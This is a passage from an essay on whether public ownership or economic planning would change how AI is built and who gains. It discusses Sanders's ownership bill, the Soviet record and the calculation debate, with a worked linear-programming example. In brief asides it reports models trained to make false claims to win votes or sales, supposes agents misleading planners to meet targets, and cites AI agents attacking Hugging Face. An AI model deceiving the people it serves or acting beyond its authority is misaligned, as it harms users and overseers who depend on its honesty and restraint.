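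Suppose a clerk costs an employer $50,000 a year. A tool that makes the clerk 20 per cent more productive is worth about $10,000 a year to the employer, while AI that does the whole job is worth up to $50,000. The clerk would much prefer the tool, but the employer is the customer, so the employer's interests shape the product. Jacobin's *The Problem With AI Is About Power, Not Technology* (2024) predicts that employers will use AI mainly to break jobs into tasks that need less skill.

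Incentives other than profit can also have this effect. El and Zou's training increased false claims more when it rewarded votes than when it rewarded sales. A government that trained AI to please voters could run into the same problem.

A reader of *The Capitalist Alignment Problem* also objected that the market for OxyContin gave customers exactly what they wanted. On this view, the problem was that what people wanted differed from what was good for them. Public ownership wouldn't fix that if officials simply gave people what they asked for.

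### Does private ownership decide who gains?

Altman himself wrote in 2021 that AI would shift power from labour to capital, and that most people would end up worse off if public policy didn't adapt. Butterick gives an older example from the political theorist Langdon Winner. In the 1950s, researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that only large growers could afford. The harvester worked as intended, and it reduced the number of tomato growers in the state from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973 and eliminated about 32,000 jobs.

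A public university invented the harvester, but who gained from it depended on who could afford to use it. Public ownership of an invention therefore doesn't guarantee that the public shares the gains. Similarly, if AI developers compete fiercely and sell their models cheaply, most of the gains will go to the businesses that use AI and to their customers, so a government that owned only the developers would collect little.

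The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* argues that the market is much less open than it looks. The main companies are almost all the same as two years ago, and even newcomers such as OpenAI and Anthropic depend on Microsoft, Amazon or Google. If these companies can keep prices high, their shares will be worth much more. The case for public ownership of developers is therefore strongest if Goldstein and Salib are wrong about how easily rivals catch up.

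### What the remedies would change

| Remedy | Slows the race? | Changes what AI is for? | Spreads the gains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public shares with votes | If the public's representatives want it to | If they want it to | Yes |
| Public shares without votes, or a tax | No | No | Yes |
| Nationalising the developers | At home, but not abroad | Possibly | Possibly |
| Public computing power | No, and it could speed it up | Yes, for the projects it supports | Partly |
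| Worker control | Depends on the workers | Yes | Mainly to those workers |
| A halt to new data centres | Yes, where it applies | No | No |

AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI companies* (2026) describes a bill from Bernie Sanders, a socialist senator from Vermont. Companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales would give half their stock to a *sovereign wealth fund*, an investment fund that a government owns. Sanders puts the fund's value at nearly $7 trillion. Seven commissioners would use the fund's shareholder votes to block decisions that hurt Americans.

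The fund would pay out 5 per cent a year, or about $350 billion, which is a little over $1,000 for each American. The clerk who lost a job to AI needed $18,000 a year to live, so the payments would have to be about 17 times larger to replace a wage. They could grow that much if AI took over most of the economy and its owners kept a large share of the income.

The payments could also undermine the public's control. OpenAI and Anthropic are still losing money, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*, so they may not pay dividends for years. If the fund sold 5 per cent of its shares each year to fund the payments, its stake would fall from 50 per cent to about 30 per cent in ten years.

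Owning part of every leading American developer could weaken the race between them. In Gan's dollar example, a lab that waits a month alone gives up $5 billion of its expected prize, but its rivals gain the same amount. An owner with equal shares in all the labs would lose nothing. But the commissioners would still have to want a slowdown, and they would have no votes in Chinese companies.

Sanders justifies the plan by pointing out that developers trained AI on books, songs, computer code and other work by millions of people. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) answers that everyone builds on earlier inventions without owing the inventors half of the result. Sanders's argument also supports a different fund from the one he proposes, because if AI draws on the knowledge of all humanity, the $350 billion should be split among 8 billion people, who would get about $44 each.

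Sanders's more direct remedy for the race itself is to halt the construction of AI data centres, which he says will "give democracy a chance to catch up", according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies*. Some local governments in the United States have already approved bans. A halt would limit future computing power but leave existing data centres running, and companies could build new ones abroad.

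Ackerman (2026) goes further than Sanders in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't control. One public owner could end competition between American developers, but an American state company might still race a Chinese one.

Governments also provide computing power themselves. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, describes how India gives its developers public money and access to computers, and may take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI. This scheme could support useful projects that no investor would fund, such as a medical model for a rare language, but it also helps more companies join the race. Kalash calls this trend "strategic capitalism" and distinguishes it from old-fashioned socialism.

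Some milder plans would share the money but leave the companies in charge. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund, and Senator Elizabeth Warren wants a tax on AI companies to support workers who lose their jobs. Lovely is wary of relying on the companies' generosity. In an interview for This Is Hell!'s *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, he noted that OpenAI had promised to pass any returns above 100 times its investors' money to its non-profit, but that nothing would force it to share them with the world.

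Other socialists look to workers instead of the state. Solidarity's *AI demands a class struggle response* says socialists should support workers who resist AI as a tool of discipline, rather than speculate about its uses under socialism. Unions can win some control this way. In 2025, American video-game performers ended a long strike with a contract that requires their consent before a company makes a digital copy of them.

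Workers at AI labs wouldn't necessarily choose to slow down. OpenAI's employees sided with Altman in 2023, when a share sale was at stake, but many AI employees signed the 2026 petition for a slowdown. Most of the people whose jobs AI might replace don't work at AI labs, so they would have no vote if only lab employees took control.

### The Soviet record

The main objection to Lovely is that countries without capitalism have also raced and caused disasters. One reader cited the Soviet Union, which spent a larger share of its national output on research in 1980 than the United States did and doesn't seem to have been more careful with the results.

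The Soviet Union had about 40,000 nuclear warheads by 1986, more than the United States ever had. It also built a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing a treaty against such weapons in 1972. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

The Soviet nuclear industry was no safer. In 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Mayak plutonium plant, and the government kept the accident secret for about thirty years. The Chernobyl reactor, which exploded in 1986, had a design flaw that could make its power surge when operators tried to shut it down. Engineers had seen signs of this flaw years earlier but hadn't made the danger clear to the operators.

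The Soviet environmental record is perhaps the most awkward for socialists, because nobody was trying to make a profit. Soviet planners diverted rivers to grow cotton, and by 1991 the Aral Sea had lost about half its area. After the Second World War, Soviet whaling fleets killed about 180,000 more whales than they reported. Captains earned bonuses for exceeding their production targets, and crews wasted much of the catch. The targets may have served people's needs even worse than profit would have, since a private fleet would have had little reason to catch whales it couldn't sell.

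Socialists can reply that the Soviet Union had to compete in a world of rival states. This explains the warheads fairly well, and also Mayak, which made plutonium for bombs. It explains the biological weapons less well, because President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, although some Soviet officials believed the Americans were cheating. It does little to explain the whales or the Aral Sea.

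Public ownership in one country wouldn't end the international race to build AI, which is a difficulty for socialists today. A socialist United States would still have rivals. The countries would need an agreement to end the race, just as capitalist countries would.

Socialists can better reply that the Soviet Union was a dictatorship, whose citizens couldn't vote the planners out or read about accidents in a free press. When the government relaxed censorship in the late 1980s, protesters helped stop several nuclear power stations. Democratic public ownership might therefore do better, but this suggests that democracy matters at least as much as who owns the reactor. Democracies with private companies have had disasters too, such as the 1984 gas leak at an American-controlled pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands.

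Lovely concedes that a socialist society would also feel pressure to build advanced AI. But he thinks companies feel it more strongly, since they can cut their wage bills and leave society to bear the risk. A government also has to worry about unrest and losing popular support. Another reader agreed that capitalism speeds up AI, because owners of computers keep the profits while officials gain little from investing in them. That reader saw this mostly as a point in capitalism's favour.

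### When the owner is also the government

Public ownership gives the government economic power on top of its political power. Under Sanders's bill, the president would nominate all seven commissioners and the Senate would confirm them. A president who wanted faster AI development could nominate commissioners who would use the public's votes to speed it up. This power would be even harder to check if AI had replaced soldiers and officials.

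Reason argues that government stakes in companies have the same result whether the left justifies them as democracy or the right as national security. The Trump administration has already taken about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel and a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which gives it unusual power over the company. The Reuters columnist Mike Dolan, in *Automatic for the people?*, reports that the Intel stake grew from $10 billion to $50 billion in less than a year. That is a good return for taxpayers, but the stake also gives the government a financial reason to regulate Intel less strictly. Dolan mentions the risk that state ownership would politicise decisions about AI.

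The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that every major technological revolution brings calls for political control. This is a reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it doesn't show that AI is as harmless as earlier technologies.

A government can reduce the danger by limiting its own power as a shareholder. Norway's fund, which Sanders cites as a model, may own at most 10 per cent of any listed company, as TAG24 notes. Kalash suggests shares without votes. But both limits would make it harder to use ownership to slow AI down or change its purpose. A government could instead limit the speed of AI development through a common rule and spread the gains through taxes, without owning the companies.

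Socialists answer that rich companies will use their wealth to weaken any such rule or tax. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and Lovely, writing in Jacobin, blamed a pressure campaign by the technology industry. But Lovely also reports that Microsoft helped lobby, unsuccessfully, for models like ChatGPT to be left out of the European Union's AI Act.

### Extinction or the workplace?

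Writers on the left disagree about whether an AI catastrophe is a real danger or a distraction. When Lovely wrote his article, socialists mostly discussed discrimination and job losses and said little about extinction. In *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, he worries that they are "ceding their seat at the table". Butterick calls literal extinction "esoteric" and thinks AI is more likely to wear down democracy by concentrating capital. Solidarity wants socialists to focus on the present.

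Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute suspects a motive behind the warnings of existential risk. She told Lovely that they take "all the air out of the room" and prevent action on present harms. Ajeya Cotra, who was then studying AI risk at Open Philanthropy, replied that belief in existential risk is very hostile to the industry, since it implies that the law should severely restrict companies.

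The signatures on a 2023 statement about extinction risk give some support to both. Altman and the heads of other leading labs signed it, but most of the nearly 700 signatories were academics, and no Meta executive or Amazon employee signed. Computer scientist Inioluwa Deborah Raji suggested that if technology companies must be the villain, they would prefer the harm to be abstract and far away. Lovely finds this explanation more plausible than the idea that the warnings are a marketing plot.

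Some of the sceptics' evidence is now out of date. Myers West and others told Lovely that they had seen no convincing evidence of AI becoming more autonomous. Since then, hundreds of OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face. This makes it harder to treat loss of control as a purely future problem, though it doesn't show that AI will kill everyone.

The two sides could support some of the same policies. Timnit Gebru, a critic of the AI safety movement, and the safety think tank GovAI have both called for stronger whistleblower protections. They are more likely to clash over which models a law should cover. In 2023, President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results, but only for models probably larger than any that existed then. Myers West called such thresholds a "massive carveout" because they leave out the systems already affecting people at work. Markus Anderljung of GovAI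 wanted some rules for existing models too, but thought regulating models that nobody had built yet would be much easier politically.

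## Could planning with AI do better than markets?

A government that owned every AI company would still have to choose between letting companies trade at market prices and planning production itself. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether such planning can work. AI has revived this dispute, known as the *socialist calculation debate*, because many arguments against planning concern how much a planner can know and compute.

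### Why planners need prices

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises accepted that a socialist state could let people trade consumer goods. If people swap one cigar for five cigarettes, officials can see how those people value one against the other. But the state would own all the *capital goods*, such as the machines, coal and iron that people use to make other things. Nobody would buy or sell these, so they would have no prices.

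Mises's example is a railway. Suppose one route takes 1,000 more tonnes of steel than another but 50,000 fewer hours of labour. If steel costs $800 a tonne and labour costs $20 an hour, a company can see that the extra $800,000 of steel saves $1 million of labour. Without prices, officials can't tell whether the steel is worth more than the labour.

Some socialists wanted to count everything in hours of labour instead. Mises answers with two products that each take ten hours to make, including the time spent extracting their raw material. One uses twice as much of a scarce material as the other, but an official who counts only hours will count them as equal. He admits that planners might manage if nothing ever changed, since they could keep repeating what the market had done.

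The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied to Mises in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936), crediting him with pointing out the problem. Under Lange's plan, as summarised in the introduction to a 1990 edition of Mises's essay, a board sets the price of every input, and managers choose the cheapest way to produce at those prices. If factories order more steel than the mills make, the board raises the price of steel, and if steel piles up, it lowers the price. Lange thought this would be fairer than capitalism, because nobody would earn income from owning capital, and would make long-term investment less wasteful.

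According to *Oskar Lange and the Competitive Solution* (2014), Mises saw Lange's proposal as a surrender. Socialists had once claimed their system was better because it got rid of markets, prices and competition, and now they wanted to bring competition back. Friedrich Hayek doubted that managers would follow Lange's rules honestly, and thought the state would need a huge bureaucracy to check their calculations.

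### Knowledge that nobody can collect

Hayek's deeper objection was that planners would never have the facts they needed. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he grants that a group of experts may be the best judges of scientific knowledge. But an economy also depends on people who know about a half-empty ship, an idle machine or a worker whose skills are underused. Officials who compile statistics have to lump together things that differ in place and quality, so they lose the details that matter.

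Prices let people use this knowledge without collecting it. If a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises, and tens of thousands of people use less tin without knowing why. Hayek thinks this matters most when conditions change, since an unchanging economy would need no new decisions.

Some knowledge is also *tacit*, meaning that people can't put it into words. A baker may feel when dough is ready without being able to explain how. And some knowledge doesn't exist until people trade. A baker who invents a new loaf can't look up how many people will buy it, so she has to offer it for sale to find out. Hayek later described competition as a procedure for discovering such facts.

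### A plan with two goods

In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed *linear programming*, a method for getting the most out of limited resources, while working on a production problem for the plywood industry. C4SS, an anarchist think tank, recommends linear programming as a way to separate problems of knowledge from problems of computation, which people often confuse.

Suppose a planner can make chairs and heaters from labour and steel, and has somehow decided what each product is worth.

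| | One chair | One heater | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 2 hours | 2 hours | 100 hours |
| Steel | 1 kg | 3 kg | 90 kg |
| Value | 25 points | 35 points | |

If *x* is the number of chairs and *y* the number of heaters, the planner wants to make 25*x* + 35*y* as large as possible, while 2*x* + 2*y* is at most 100 and *x* + 3*y* is at most 90. A plan that uses up both inputs satisfies *x* + *y* = 50 and *x* + 3*y* = 90. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 2*y* = 40, so the planner makes 20 heaters and 30 chairs, worth 1,450 points. Making only chairs would yield 1,250 points, and making only heaters 1,050.

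With one more hour of labour, the best plan makes 0.75 more chairs and 0.25 fewer heaters, which adds 10 points. With one more kilogram of steel, it makes 0.5 more heaters and 0.5 fewer chairs, which adds 5 points. These gains are the *shadow prices* of labour and steel, meaning how much an extra unit of each would be worth to the planner.

Managers can use shadow prices just as they use market prices. At 10 points an hour for labour and 5 points a kilogram for steel, a chair costs 25 points to make and a heater costs 35, so both break even. Suppose an engineer finds a way to make a chair with one less hour of labour but 3 kg more steel. That chair would cost 30 points, so the manager should reject the idea, and can do so without knowing anything about heaters. The manager still needs to know how many chairs to make, since chairs break even at any quantity.

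Mises came close to this idea when he wrote that officials might value a machine or a material by working out what people would lose without it, but he thought they couldn't express the result in a common unit like money. Shadow prices do express it in a common unit, so in principle a planner can calculate without private owners. But the planner needs every number in the table, and Hayek objected that nobody can collect them all.

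Some markets already work partly this way. Every few minutes, American electricity grid operators use a computer to find the cheapest way to meet demand, and power stations are paid the shadow prices from that calculation. The operators don't have to guess the stations' costs, because the owners submit offers. This shows what a planner can do when there is one standard product and thousands of sellers have a reason to take part.

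### How large a plan can a computer solve?

Lange (1967) thought computers had settled the argument. He said that if he were rewriting his reply to Hayek, he would put the equations on a computer and have the answer in less than a second.

The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell made a more detailed case in their 1993 book *Towards a New Socialism*. They point out that each product is made directly from only a few of the economy's millions of products. A computer can therefore guess the resources a plan requires, check the guess against the outputs people want, correct it and repeat. If there are 12 million products, each made directly from 100 others, one round takes about 1.2 billion steps. A computer that does a billion steps a second can finish 20 rounds in 24 seconds.

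Cockshott and Cottrell would pay people in tokens for their hours of work. If a product sold for more tokens than the hours it took to make, planners would make more of it. Mises's objection about scarce materials applies to this scheme unless planners ration those materials separately.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi replies in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012) that the method, as Cockshott described it in 1990, solves a much easier problem than the planner's. It resembles checking that 30 chairs and 20 heaters take 100 hours and 90 kg. The hard part is working out that 30 and 20 are the right numbers, and choosing among different ways to make each product. Shalizi notes that Cockshott's later papers state the harder problem but don't include an estimate of how long it would take to solve.

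Shalizi's *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) estimates how long a computer would take to plan an economy. For the best methods he knew of, the number of steps guaranteed to be enough grows roughly as the number of variables to the power of 3.5, so a plan with a thousand times as many variables takes about 30 billion times as long. The Soviet Union had about 12 million products in 1983, and Shalizi generously assumes that a computer could plan for them all in one second. But a coat in Moscow is no use to someone in Smolensk, so the planner has to treat the same coat in two cities as two products. With a thousand locations, the calculation takes about a thousand years.

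As far as anyone knows, computing only the prices is just as hard for planners as computing a full plan. Accepting a slightly worse plan saves very little time.

Shalizi's figure is an upper limit, however, and real problems are often easier. The optimisation expert Martin Grötschel observed that one production planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003, thanks to better computers and better methods. Another improvement of that size would cut Shalizi's thousand years to about 12 minutes. But even with that improvement, the calculation would take more than 700,000 years if the planner distinguished a million places and dates instead of a thousand. Whether such planning is feasible therefore depends on how much detail the plan needs as well as on computing power.

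Fixed costs make planning even harder. Suppose the planner has to spend 40 hours of labour setting up a workshop before anyone can make a heater. That leaves 60 hours, and the best plan that includes the workshop is 30 heaters and no chairs, worth 1,050 points. Skipping the workshop and making 50 chairs is better. A computer can compare two such plans easily, but with 30 possible workshops there are more than a billion combinations. This is the problem of *non-convexity*, where a mixture of two good plans may be a bad plan. It causes trouble for markets too, and the second welfare theorem assumes that it doesn't arise.

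A market also doesn't have to find the best possible plan. Shalizi cites work by Rob Axtell showing that people who trade in pairs can settle on prices much faster than any known central method, although the result depends on who happens to trade with whom first. To beat real markets, planners only have to beat this imperfect result. Shalizi thinks planning works well for problems of limited size, and expects that size to grow with computing power.

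### What AI could and couldn't solve

AI could make some of Hayek's local knowledge much easier to collect. Software can already track half-empty ships, and a model that watches thousands of bakers might learn to judge dough, even if none of them could describe how they do it. AI could also forecast demand, but if one planner relies on one forecast, a mistake affects every factory. Companies that risk their own money on different forecasts will also make mistakes, but some will probably be right.

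People may also lie to the planner. Suppose the chair factory wants an easy target and reports that a chair takes 3 hours instead of 2. The planner's computer will then order about 17 chairs and 24 heaters, and 17 of the 100 hours of labour will go to waste. A faster computer won't prevent this waste, because it will use the same false report.

Soviet factory managers gamed their targets much as the whaling captains did. As Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014) explains, a manager judged on quantity did better by making ten million defective products than slightly fewer excellent ones. AI could catch some of this, for example by comparing a factory's reports with its electricity use, but managers could also use AI to forge matching records. If AI agents ran the factories and planners rewarded them for meeting targets, the agents might learn to mislead the planners, as El and Zou's models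 learned to mislead customers.

A planner also can't look up what people will want from products that don't exist yet. In *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, the technology critic Evgeny Morozov quotes a 1991 paper by the economists James Buchanan and Viktor Vanberg, who argued that even an all-knowing and benevolent planner couldn't create what nobody has yet imagined. AI weakens this argument somewhat, because it can propose new products. But somebody still has to decide which of its many proposals to try, and people often don't know whether they want something until they have used it.

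The planner's computer also can't determine which goals the economy should serve. In the example, if a heater were worth 45 points instead of 35, the shadow price of steel would double to 10 and that of labour would fall to 7.5. The value placed on heaters therefore affects the value placed on everyone's work, and voting may not resolve disputes about it. Suppose a third of voters rank homes first, hospitals second and free time third. Another third rank hospitals first, free time second and homes third, and the rest rank free time first, homes second and hospitals third. Two thirds then prefer homes to hospitals, two thirds prefer hospitals to free time, and two thirds prefer free time to homes, so whichever option is put first, a majority would prefer another.

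Markets still involve a choice about whose wants come first, even though no one votes on it. Shalizi argues, in a passage quoted in *Linear Programming Will Save Us From the Invisible Hand* (2012), that a market that responds only to demand backed by money puts the whims of the rich above the needs of the poor.

If AI made enough of everything, there would be much less to plan. Suppose people wanted only 20 chairs and 10 heaters. Making them would take 60 hours of labour and 50 kg of steel, leaving some of both to spare, so both shadow prices would be zero. People could take what they liked. Shalizi finds this conceivable, but thinks it would require complete automation or enough volunteers. Even then, land by the sea would be scarce.

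AI agents would also make the economy harder to plan than the Soviet economy of 1983, which a planner with a modern computer might have managed quite well. If agents let every product come in ten personalised versions, planning would take about 3,000 times as much computing, by Shalizi's formula. Agents could also change their orders every minute, or predict the planner's decisions and hoard whatever is about to run short.

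### The Austrian reply today

Followers of Mises don't think AI has changed anything essential. Mises Wire's *Does AI lead to Socialism?* repeats that socialism has no market prices for producer goods, and notes that the socialist author Robert Heilbroner conceded in 1990 that Mises had been right about the Soviet Union. It also predicts that people will find new kinds of work if AI takes their jobs, because human wants are unlimited.

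The article doesn't discuss shadow prices, which are the obvious challenge to Mises. Hayek's argument is a better defence of the Austrian position. The price of a machine depends on what people will want in ten years, and investors who disagree about this bet their own money on their predictions. A planner can calculate a shadow price for the machine, but only after assuming what people will want.

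Computerised planning has had little practical testing. In the early 1970s, Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile connected state factories to a computer in the capital by telex, a network for sending typed messages. Mises Wire's *Allende's Central Planning Machine* links the project to Lange's hopes. The government used the network to direct its remaining lorries during a strike in 1972, but Pinochet's coup ended the experiment a year later.

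### Planning only the investment

Aaron Benanav, a socialist scholar at Cornell University, wants to plan investment and leave most daily decisions to firms. He summarises his proposal in *A Real Political Economy of Technology*. People would receive credits to spend on consumer goods, while firms would use separate points to pay for supplies and other costs. Firms couldn't turn leftover points into personal income or use them to expand. To expand, they would ask an investment board for funds. Elected representatives of workers, consumers and the wider public would sit on each board with technical experts. A public database would help the board compare proposals by their effects on, for example, pollution or working conditions, but the board would make the decision.

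A school that wants to try an existing AI tool can do so from its own budget. But if it wants to build a new system for the whole district, costing 20 to 30 million points, the education board has to weigh that against everything else it could fund with the only 100 million it has to invest that year.

Benanav's economy would have prices for many capital goods, because firms would still buy supplies from one another. Mises considered a similar arrangement, in which a state coal syndicate sells to a state iron syndicate. He thought the prices would mean nothing unless each syndicate owned what it used. This seems too strong, since a manager with a fixed budget has a reason to look for cheaper coal. But a manager who can't keep the savings has less reason to look hard.

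Morozov objects in *Socialism After AI* that Benanav treats technology as a tool for serving values people already have, when AI also changes those values. Nobody voted to make chatbots part of everyday life, and people are working out what they think about authorship, teaching and intimacy as they use them. In terms of the linear programme, making heaters changes how much people value chairs. Morozov would rather have cities, cooperatives and movements run many AI projects of their own and find out what the technology is good for.

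Benanav answers that large AI projects compete for computing power, energy and skilled staff, so somebody has to choose among them. He says his boards would choose between rival projects, see what happened and change their minds, without needing to settle their values in advance. He also prefers to invest in green energy, partly because he thinks developers keep announcing AI agents without delivering them. That claim became hard to defend after AI agents attacked Hugging Face.

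In his reply, Morozov complains that Benanav is still arguing over the calculation debate of the 1930s, while capitalism now wins people over by promising them the power to create. He thinks few people would fight for a society of committees. He may be right, but this doesn't answer Benanav's question. Morozov wants his experiments to have "real resources", and if two cities want the same chips, they need a market, a board or some other way to decide who gets them.

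Leif Weatherby, a third participant in the exchange published by The Ideas Letter, argues that AI could take over the work of chief executives. Morozov responds that a chief executive's main job is persuading investors, and that he will believe AI can do this when an AI persuades the rulers of Saudi Arabia to invest a billion dollars.

### Would planned economies still race?

Like nationalisation, planning could end a race among companies within one country. In Eurozine's *Digital socialism*, a speech from 2019, Morozov called AI almost a classic public good, which society should develop once and then share. Ten American and Chinese companies were each spending $10 billion or more a year on research, and he estimated that about 90 per cent of this was wasted because they were all teaching their systems the same skills. He would be right if the ten projects were identical, but OpenAI overtook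 Google, and DeepSeek later found a much cheaper way to train a model, which a single project might have missed.

Morozov also wanted Europe to control its own digital infrastructure. If Europe, the United States and China each built one public AI system, there would be less duplication, but the three would still be rivals. Benanav blames both profit and geopolitical rivalry for where investment goes today. His boards would remove the profit motive, but voters who feared a foreign power could still elect representatives who wanted to beat it.

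Suppose the planner with the chairs and heaters has to match a rival's five military drones, each of which takes 4 hours of labour and 4 kg of steel. At the shadow prices, the labour and steel for each drone are worth 60 points, or 300 for all five. The best plan is now 25 chairs, 15 heaters and five drones, and the value of the chairs and heaters falls from 1,450 points to 1,150. Better planning shows exactly how much the country gives up to match its rival, and it might even let the country build the drones with less labour and steel. But the planner still can't safely stop building them unless the rival stops too.

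If the rival has the same economy, both countries would gain 300 points by agreeing to build none. Planning could make such an agreement easier to keep, because a government that tracked every chip and power station could show its records to foreign inspectors. But planning could also make cheating easier, because the government could falsify those records with no private suppliers or shareholders to notice.
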